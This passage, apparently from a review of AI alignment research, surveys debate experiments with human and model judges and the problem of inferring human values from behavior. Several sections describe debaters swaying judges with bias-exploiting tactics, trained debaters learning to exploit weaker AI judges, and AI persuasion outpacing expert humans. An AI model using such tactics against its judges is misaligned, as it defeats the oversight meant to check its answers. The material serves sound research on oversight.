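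### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, short debates did not help judges in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have brought back to the judge's attention. Recchia and colleagues note that stronger consultants made judges less accurate.

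Newer studies look at people who start with a true or false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, 22.9% of judgments went from right to wrong after a consultancy, compared with 8.6% after a debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* (October 2026) covers 507 people and ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the participants held a false general belief about their topic. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, made three statements of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it.

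The researchers also combined judges' votes. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence also helped predict whether an individual judge was right. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one side defending the true solution. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a known bias. It repeated an early framing of the case, padded its argument, slipped in a logical fallacy or used empty jargon. The researchers wrote these tactics in by hand rather than training the debaters to exploit the judges.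 Each of 369 people then judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the real culprit.

On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of participants could identify the side using a tactic, and those who did were less likely to vote for it (48% versus 63%).

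This is direct evidence that human judges make errors a debater can deliberately induce, but it is hard to infer how large the effect would be with trained debaters. Liu and colleagues kept only the debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, which favors tactics that work. They also reused the other side's speeches from the version without the tactic, so the opponent had no chance to expose it and the experiment did not test debate's premise that such exposure works.

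The judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). But each story kept the same speaking order in every version, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier to judge.

### Does persuasive AI undermine debate?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade when nobody argues back. AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly arguing for positions on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a neutral chat, these debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

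In a separate test, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. On average, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the human debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters.

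These conversations had no opposing side, and most of the questions had no correct answer, so they cannot show whether a lie is more persuasive than its refutation. In a debate between two AI systems, both sides write equally fast, and the rules keep statements short. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. Debate must therefore rely on the opponent to expose falsehoods and on the judge to give those corrections enough weight.

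Irving and colleagues foresaw a problem with the second part. Under their rules, a debater should lose if the opponent refutes any of its points, because that is what makes short debates powerful. They worried that a judge who has seen one weak point refuted may still believe a more moving point from the same debater. This would most help a debater that makes many claims at once.

### Model judges and trained debaters

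Since human judges are slow, developers may use a weaker AI model as the judge. Debate has had mixed results with these judges too. In the October 2026 study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One debater proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge mostly summarized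 the objections without checking them. These differences may explain when debate helps, but with only five pairings, that is a plausible hypothesis more than an established rule. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Training is the harder test because it lets debaters discover the judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* describes a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

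In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues found less exploitation with debate than with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. They instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject solutions that rest on advanced results without proof, since a debater might cite theorems that do not exist. In doing so, they corrected Q by hand for weaknesses they already knew about. Both experiments used AI judges on problems with definite answers, so they don't show how quickly trained debaters would find the weaknesses of a human judge, or of any judge on questions that nobody can check.

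## Can behavior reveal both values and irrationality?

Correcting Q by hand requires a designer who knows how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine cannot get this knowledge just by watching people, however much data it has. Even a perfect world model, P, which predicts everything a person does, including her mistakes, would not let the machine tell what she wants.

### What a perfect world model leaves open

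If P is perfect, the machine has the person's whole policy. It then looks for a planner g and a reward function R that are compatible with her behavior, meaning that g(R) equals this policy.

The main theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Observing behavior can therefore rule out planners that could never produce the policy, but it can't rule out any reward function.

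If the shopper who is tired in the evening now buys cake every time, at least three explanations fit her behavior perfectly.

| Account of the shopper | How she chooses (g) | Value of cake | Value of fruit | What a machine should buy her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes cake | Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational, dislikes cake | Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
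| Indifferent planner | Takes cake whatever she values | 0 | 0 | Either |

Her behavior also fits the account the machine's designers would probably accept, that she prefers fruit but plans badly when tired. P eliminates some pairs, such as a fully rational shopper who prefers fruit. But every compatible pair gives her actual behavior a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior. If the machine initially rates the rational cake lover nine times as likely as the tired fruit lover, that ratio will be the same after it has observed a million evenings.

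Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of the same paper, also work out how much this ignorance could matter. They measure regret, the value a machine loses by following its policy instead of the best one. For any reward function R and any policy the machine might follow,

regret under R + regret under −R = best possible value under R − worst possible value under R

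The worst policy for a reward function R is the best policy for −R. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of the two regrets is half the gap or more. The human's behavior is compatible with both R and −R, so observing her can't rule out the one with the larger regret. This is true even for the R with the widest gap, so the machine's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

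If values lie between −1 and 1, the largest regret from one purchase is 2, when the machine buys something worth −1 instead of something worth 1. A machine that always buys cake risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst case to 1, the lowest possible value.

This bound concerns the worst case and does not imply that a machine will usually do badly. If the prior strongly favors sensible accounts of people, the expected regret may be small. The theorem shows only that low regret has to come from the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about an experiment by Evans and colleagues that inferred simulated people's restaurant preferences and planning biases together. The experiment did well, but it considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational.

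Human ratings leave the same gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a rater's choice between two answers by

log odds of picking A = attention × (r(A) − r(B)) + default

where the default is a pull toward one answer that has nothing to do with its value. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the comparisons exactly. In the antibiotics example, raters chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is log odds of 0.41. They might value agreement by 0.41 more and have no default. Or they might value the correction by 1 more, pay full attention (a multiplier of 1) and have a default of 1.41 toward whatever sounds kind. More comparisons of the same sort cannot separate these.

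### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might use it to dismiss the anti-rational shopper. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. In the standard prior based on this measure, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability.

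They then describe three degenerate pairs, which fit the policy but reveal nothing about the person:

- an indifferent planner, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else;
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

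All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these pairs are not much more complex than the policy.

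The argument about opposite values is shorter still. Define the reversed planner −g as the one that does with R what g would do with −R. Reversing both the planner and the reward function then changes nothing:

(−g)(−R) = g(R)

Suppose the intended pair of values and irrationality describes a woman who pursues her goals with a few lapses. Another pair, in which she wants the opposite and pursues it disastrously with a few lucky successes, fits her behavior equally well. The two pairs have similar complexity because a short instruction converts one into the other.

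These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone who already knew the intended pair could contrive a language in which the single character "0" stands for that pair, and Occam's razor would then select it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. It doesn't exclude the greedy pairs either, if planners may read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a pair that used the indifferent planner in some of her situations and the greedy planner in the rest could still meet that requirement.

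### Is the intended pair really more complex?

The razor favors a degenerate pair over the intended one only if the intended pair is also noticeably more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because it contains so much detail about bias. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would need to include the size of this effect for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since they imply either that people never err or that they always do.

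Critics have objected that this compares the wrong things, because every degenerate pair contains the policy, and some program has to generate that policy. If people work by planning toward things they want, the shortest such program may be the intended pair itself. Each degenerate pair would then consist of the intended pair plus extra code, so the intended pair would be simpler by Occam's razor. The intended pair can be enormously complex and still be the simplest way to produce human behavior.

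Armstrong answers that the intended pair has to yield the biases as well as the policy, so its program should be longer unless the biases follow from the policy in some simple way. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have failed to find such a way, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that none exists.

That evidence is weak because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy, let alone the shortest program for it. Past failures are therefore little evidence of how such a program would be structured. If it did consist of a planner and a reward function, the biases would be easy to compute from it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conjecture that the intended pair is more complex, and the objection shows that they have not established this.

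The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because a programmer can write "take the lowest" as briefly as "take the highest", and can record what a person dislikes as briefly as what she likes. If reversing a pair always took ten extra bits, a prior that halves with each bit would favor the original by about 1,000 to 1, but which version is shorter may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. So even if the critics are right about the degenerate pairs, a designer can't rely on simplicity to tell a person's values from their opposite.

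The critics answer that the same argument would apply to physics. A physicist could also alter the laws of nature and the starting conditions of the universe so that the changes cancel out, yet Occam's razor is enough for physicists in practice. But such changes leave a physicist's predictions intact, and experiments can apply the same laws to many different starting conditions. A value learner separates R from the planner and maximizes it alone, and it can't give the shopper different values to see how the same planner would act on them.

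Another objection, from a forum user called Veedrac, was that the symmetry holds between mathematical functions but not between physical people. A person who competently pursues a good life is physically different from one who incompetently pursues a terrible one. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that preferences are an interpretation people place on someone, not a fact about her. They feel like a fact because humans instinctively interpret each other in the same way. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. Some things are hotter than others, even though the scale is a convention and could just as well give hotter things lower numbers.

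Veedrac may well be right that liking something is a real state of a person. If so, the evidence for a person's values includes more than their behavior, and the theorem concerns only behavior.

### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning knew long before 2018 that many reward functions explain the same behavior. Most of their results concern milder problems, which arise even when Q is correct.

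The best known is reward shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward for taking action a in situation s with

new R(s, a) = R(s, a) + discount factor × (average h of the next situation) − h(s)

The person's behavior stays the same. In the gym example, arriving was worth −8 and leaving 9, so at a discount factor of 0.90 the detour was worth −8 + 0.90 × 9 = 0.1. If h is 10 in the gym and 0 elsewhere, arriving is worth −8 + 9 = 1 and leaving is worth 9 − 10 = −1. The detour is still worth 1 − 0.90 = 0.1, even though she dislikes arriving under the original values and likes it under the new ones.

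Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of a reward function behavior leaves undetermined. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. Her policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one, so 10 of the reward function's numbers remain free. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity of this kind if the analyst knows the discount factor and how actions lead to new situations.

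Observing people who plan over different horizons can remove this ambiguity. Suppose a friend has the same tastes as the woman in the gym example but a discount factor of 0.50. On the original account, the detour is worth −8 + 4.5 = −3.5 to the friend, who would take it 3% of the time at β = 1. On the shaped account, it is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the friend would take it 62% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior under the same reward function with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines that function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for when a set of environments is different enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if the researcher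 can design the environments, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that the behavior of people with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards.

Instead of running an experiment, economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each situation, such as zero for leaving a shop without buying, and calculate the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit a person's behavior perfectly and still mispredict what she would do in a new environment. Their example is an estimator that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it. This estimator always fits her behavior, and it closely resembles the greedy pair because it effectively assumes that she values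 whatever she does.

The trade-off between reward and β is more persistent, because behavior depends on their product in every environment and over every horizon. A shopper who chooses cake over fruit 90% of the time might value cake 2.2 more than fruit and have β = 1, or value it 1 more and have β = 2.2. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers rewards and rationality together in competitive games, gets a unique answer only by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. If that size is wrong, the method still recovers the rewards' relative importance.

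The size of the gain matters when the machine weighs her values against something it did not learn from her choices, such as a penalty of 1.5 for an extra trip to the shop. The machine would make the trip for a gain of 2.2 but not for 1.

| Two accounts that explain the same behavior | Do different environments separate them? | Do different horizons separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward function and a shaped version of it | Yes, if the environments differ enough | Yes |
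| A reward function and the same one plus a constant | No | No |
| Rewards twice as large with half the β | No | No |
| A planner and reward function, and both reversed | No | No |

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the person cannot change how long the task lasts. Otherwise, a bonus for every step gives the person a reason to prolong the task.

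The last row shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann added. Because (−g)(−R) = g(R) holds in every environment and over every horizon, the anti-rational shopper will behave like the rational one in any shop the researcher can build. Cao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the person follows a noisy form of optimal behavior with a known amount of noise, which means assuming that Q is right. Rawat and Rust note that researchers have done relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited.

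### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" gives the researcher unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, including her answers to every question anyone could ask her. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He called the problem easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thought it was still wide open.

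Copying the table may be enough for a machine that only has to drive as well as an expert. But Christiano was interested in machines that make better decisions than any available expert, and such machines need a model of which parts of a person's behavior are mistakes. He therefore called this error model "the main affair."

In narrow tasks, a crude error model can be good enough. A driver going from one place to another is approximately rational, and random noise accounts for most of her mistakes. Christiano doubted that this would work for designing a city or running a company, where actions have much wider consequences. He expected a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behavior. He also didn't think that studying what the brain is optimized for would help, since the most likely answer is reproductive success, which is not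 what people mean by their values.

Christiano's argument is less rigorous than Armstrong and Mindermann's but in one way more convincing, because it doesn't depend on strange planners. Two sensible people could study the same complete table and still disagree about whether the shopper's cake is a weakness or one of her pleasures. The table couldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about everything she would do and say.

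### What a designer could add

Separating values from irrationality requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that observation cannot supply. They hope a few simple ones would let a machine infer the rest from data. Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, but they consider it too strong.

In some settings, a designer can assume the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer the players' beliefs about their chances from where they chose to serve, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained their suboptimal play. Few people would dispute that servers want to win, but there is no equally safe assumption about what someone wants from an evening at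 home.

People constantly judge that others are acting against their own interests, and they often agree about when this is happening. The theorem implies that they cannot have learned to do this from behavior alone, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must already share some normative assumptions. A machine might acquire these assumptions from labeled examples. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) imagines telling it that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often overlook options they have never seen. In his optimistic scenario, a few such labels are enough for the machine to make sense of everything people have written about preferences and bias.

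In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled to learn from labeled examples. Anchoring works much like a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias resemble neither anchoring nor each other. Some moral feelings about purity rely on the same mechanisms as disgust. The machine would then sort the labeled cases correctly but make mistakes on new ones, however intelligent it was, because the examples would not determine the boundaries between categories.

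People's judgments also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their values. A designer who relies on human judgment must therefore decide whose judgment to use and under what conditions.

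If the shopper tells the machine that she would rather have fruit, her statement is also behavior, so the theorem applies to it. She may be sincere, or she may love cake and say what sounds respectable. Treating her words as a report of her values is a normative assumption, though a much more plausible one than assuming that she never errs.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone's preferences should affect both, while many biases affect them differently, so a difference between the two may point to a bias. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. The method can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally, and a difference doesn't show which of them is mistaken. In the antibiotics example, the mistake was in the raters' approval.

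A designer might assume that people usually do fairly well by their own standards, so the regret of their actual policy is low. This excludes the account on which the shopper is anti-rational and always makes the worst purchase available. But it also counts against the intended account, on which she loses something every time she is tired, and favors the accounts on which she never errs. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the indifferent and greedy pairs have exactly zero regret. The designer therefore has to limit the assumption by saying roughly how often people fail.

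Regret might help supply that limit. If the shopper wishes every morning that she had bought fruit, a designer could treat her choices on tired evenings as lapses. But this assumes that she judges better in the morning, and in the evening she might say that her morning self is too strict.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to define manipulation. An AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in situations where her own policy has high regret. This definition fits the heroin example well, but only a machine that already has the right reward function R can apply it. It also has no natural zero point, so an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding her reward function to some degree.

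Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and the difference should be detectable in their brains. If the shopper's brain compares cake with fruit when she is rested but skips the comparison when she is tired, that supports the view that her tired purchases are lapses. The theorems don't rule out this kind of evidence, because they concern what a machine can infer from a policy alone.

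Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Armstrong's post, asked whether a perfect model of the brain would be enough. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. A complete model would describe every connection but wouldn't label any part as a preference. Suppose two components both receive sensory information and influence action. A designer could call one "beliefs" and the other "preferences", or swap the names, and either choice would fit the wiring diagram. Someone could even attach both names to parts that only pass signals along, and treat the rest of the brain as the planner.

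Further assumptions would narrow the choice. For instance, we could assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives, and that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany a personal crisis. Each assumption excludes some labelings, and with enough of them only one might remain. But the brain may not contain a separate component for preferences. If the shopper's pleasure in cake, her habit of buying it and her wish to eat better depend on different circuits, someone would still have to decide which of them the machine should serve, even if a scan showed how each one works.

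## Can a human model be learned together with the values?

Behavior alone cannot separate values from irrationality, so any method that learns the planner along with the values needs an extra assumption. Some methods fix almost the whole planner in advance and learn only one number or pick from a short list of options. Others fix little about the planner in advance but usually need practice tasks where the researchers already know what the person wants.

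### Learning how noisy people are

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* leaves only β unknown. It covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it assumes that each player responds to the other's actual play with Boltzmann rationality. Payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

ln(frequency of a / frequency of b) = β × (value of a − value of b)

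The observed frequencies give the left side, and solving the equations for all the actions gives the feature weights multiplied by β. Behavior determines only this product, so the method assumes that the squares of the true weights sum to 1. If there are two features and the products are 3 and 4, β must be 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The method also requires β to be positive, which excludes a player who aims for the worst outcome.

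In simulated games with 10,000 observations each, the average error in the weights was 0.12. A standard method given the true β had an error of 0.14. Its error rose to 0.50 when β was set to twice the true value and to 1.04 when β was set to half, which are almost exactly the errors that come from halving and doubling every weight, respectively.

### Choosing among a few planners

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses three hand-written planners, all with Boltzmann noise. One does not discount the future. The other two use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so a reward becomes much more attractive when it is close. The "naive" planner models a person who does not foresee this change in herself, and the "sophisticated" planner models one who does. The system uses Bayes' rule to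 jointly infer the type of planner, the discounting, the noise, the person's tastes and her beliefs about the world.

In one of their examples, a woman walks toward a vegetarian cafe but turns into a donut shop on the way, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. If she had wanted donuts and planned well, she would have gone to the closer branch. A naive planner explains the detour. Suppose k = 1, donuts are worth 6, the closer branch is 3 steps away and the cafe is 6. The shop where she stops is 2 steps from the cafe. If the cafe is worth V, then

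she sets out for the cafe: V / 7 > 6 / 4, so V > 10.5

she stops for donuts: V / 3 < 6, so V < 18

Her lapse therefore shows that she prefers the cafe, but values it less than three times as much as the donuts. A sophisticated planner with similar tastes would take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Someone who takes that route might instead be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know has closed, and the system keeps that possibility open.

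Given data in which someone chose donuts twice and the cafe once, the system assigned a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. A version without the discounting planners inferred that she preferred donuts. The 59% depends on the prior, and it rises if random slips are assumed to be less likely.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two walks. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. They had already seen the same person go to the cafe twice, so they had a reason to think she liked it. Still, their ratings suggest that the list of planners resembles the one people use to explain each other's behavior.

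The method avoids non-identifiability because its list includes no anti-rational planner. A bias missing from the list can still distort the inferred tastes, as with Alice's procrastination.

### Learning what a person wrongly believes

A short list can't cover all the false beliefs someone might have about how a vehicle or a tool responds. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) learns those beliefs from behavior. It assumes that people act almost optimally given what they expect their actions to do, and that these expectations stay the same across tasks.

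Suppose a thruster moves a spacecraft 2.5 meters for each second it fires. A player fires it for 2 seconds and moves 5 meters. She may have wanted to move 5 meters, or she may have wanted to move 10 and believed the thruster was twice as strong as it is. If researchers know the landing pad was 10 meters away, they can conclude she overestimates the thruster's strength. When she later fires it for 3 seconds toward an unknown target, they can infer she was aiming for a point 15 meters away instead of 7.5.

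So the added assumption is that the goals of some tasks are known. One known goal is not enough, because someone who always heads for the same pad might believe that every button leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several goals. They also try restricting the person's beliefs to outcomes that some available action could produce.

In simulated grid worlds, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, but succeeded when given the beliefs that the new method had learned. Another system, designed to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

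Twelve people then played the spacecraft-landing game that Hong and colleagues also used. In the learned model of their beliefs, the game ran more slowly than it really did. An assistance program used this model to work out what movement a player expected from each command, then chose the command that would produce that movement in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

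This is good evidence that the learned model is useful for assistance, but Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated people. The improvement also doesn't prove that players had false beliefs. Slow reactions could make someone play as though the game were slower, and the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped whatever the players believed.

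### Learning the whole planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network as the planner. It takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the researchers can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner to fit a person's behavior, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards. They assumed that the person plans in the same way on similar maps, and they tried two ways of getting past the theorem:

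- **Known rewards.** They trained the network on 7,000 policies whose rewards they knew, froze it, and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others.
- **Near-optimality.** They first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior. Starting from an optimal planner makes it unlikely that training will end with an anti-rational one.

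Six kinds of simulated people moved around grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. One kind planned optimally, and another planned only a few steps ahead. Two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. One overestimated how reliably its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. Each kind came in a version with Boltzmann noise and a version without. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred rewards.

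| Human model used for inference | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started at optimality, then learned with the rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| The same without the optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
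| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The 3% result illustrates the theorem. Without an added assumption, the planner and the rewards together reproduced the behavior, but the rewards were useless. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, this version still predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version with the optimal start. A designer who chose by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version with the useless rewards.

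Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than assuming a fixed one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network is much larger than this benefit, because when learning from the optimal person, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward and the learned networks only about 87%. The table supports this for the six people without noise, since the exact calculation did well with them even though five were biased. With noisy people, it did far worse than the learned planners. An exact calculation with the right amount of noise would have been a fairer comparison, but the reported results don't include one.

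Shah and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people, but they expected real people to have different biases in different tasks. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah called the version with known rewards "unrealistic in practice". He also could not formally define what it means to plan "the same" way on two maps, since a planner could contain a separate rule for each map. In the code, planning the same way meant using one neural network and relying on the tendency of such networks to learn simple rules.

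Filan suggested lottery tickets as a source of known rewards. If someone would rather have a ticket than nothing, two tickets should be worth twice as much to her, because they double her chance of winning. However, this assumes she is rational about small probabilities, and whether she is rational about them is one of the things that learning a planner is supposed to reveal. By then Shah mostly thought Boltzmann rationality was a reasonable default, although he still expected an AI using it to misread systematic mistakes as preferences.

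### Going straight from behavior to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behavior paired with the correct rewards, so that it can predict the rewards behind new behavior without a planner. The person can be irrational in any way, provided that the new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

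With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction provably approaches the average reward among people who behave that way. If 70% of the people who buy cake on tired evenings value it at 1 and the other 30% at −1, the prediction for a new buyer is 0.4. No system can do better on average from the same evidence, but this one would still buy cake for the 30% who dislike it.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 100 demonstrations of each. In some experiments, the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The network learned to correct for this because the labels gave the goal's true location. No amount of unlabeled behavior can identify this anti-rational case. In a harder task, the demonstrations only gestured toward where an object should go. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed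 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested their approach on Shah and colleagues' grids. For each of the twelve simulated people, it recovered nearly all the reward and did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it avoids the errors that come from approximating a planner and then running it backwards.

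The labels are the main obstacle. Each training task came with 10,000 situations labeled with their true rewards, which are easy to produce in a simulator. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, the arm closed half the distance in a simple reaching task and 2% when it had to pick something up and place it. Where labels were missing, the network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the policy moved the arm there.

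### Is it worth modeling a person as an agent?

Supervised reward inference drops the assumption that people plan toward goals, but that assumption can help a machine predict behavior. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) shows this in a driving simulation where a robot car approaches two trucks that block the middle and right lanes. The robot's best move is to enter the left lane in front of a human driver, who will slow down to make room.

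The researchers compared two models of the driver. One assumes that she wants to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and learns how much weight she gives to each. The other, a "black box" neural network, predicts her next moves without assuming that she wants anything. Both started with data from a driver alone on the road.

The agent-based model let the robot merge ahead of the human driver almost from the start, since a driver who wants to avoid collisions will brake for a car that cuts in. The black box's training data had no examples of her reacting to another car, so it predicted that she wouldn't, and the robot waited for her to pass. Letting the robot collect more data by driving didn't help, because it never cut in and so never recorded her making room. The black box caught up only after the researchers added data from a robot that was already using the best maneuver,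 and it needed about ten times as much data as the agent-based model.

Swamy and colleagues then simulated drivers who violated the agent-based model's assumptions. Some had blind spots, some planned only one step ahead, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. With enough data, the black-box model matched the agent-based model in most cases but did not outperform it, although the researchers expect that it usually would. They attribute the result partly to luck. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and the false prediction that an aggressive driver would yield led it to merge early, which helped it later.

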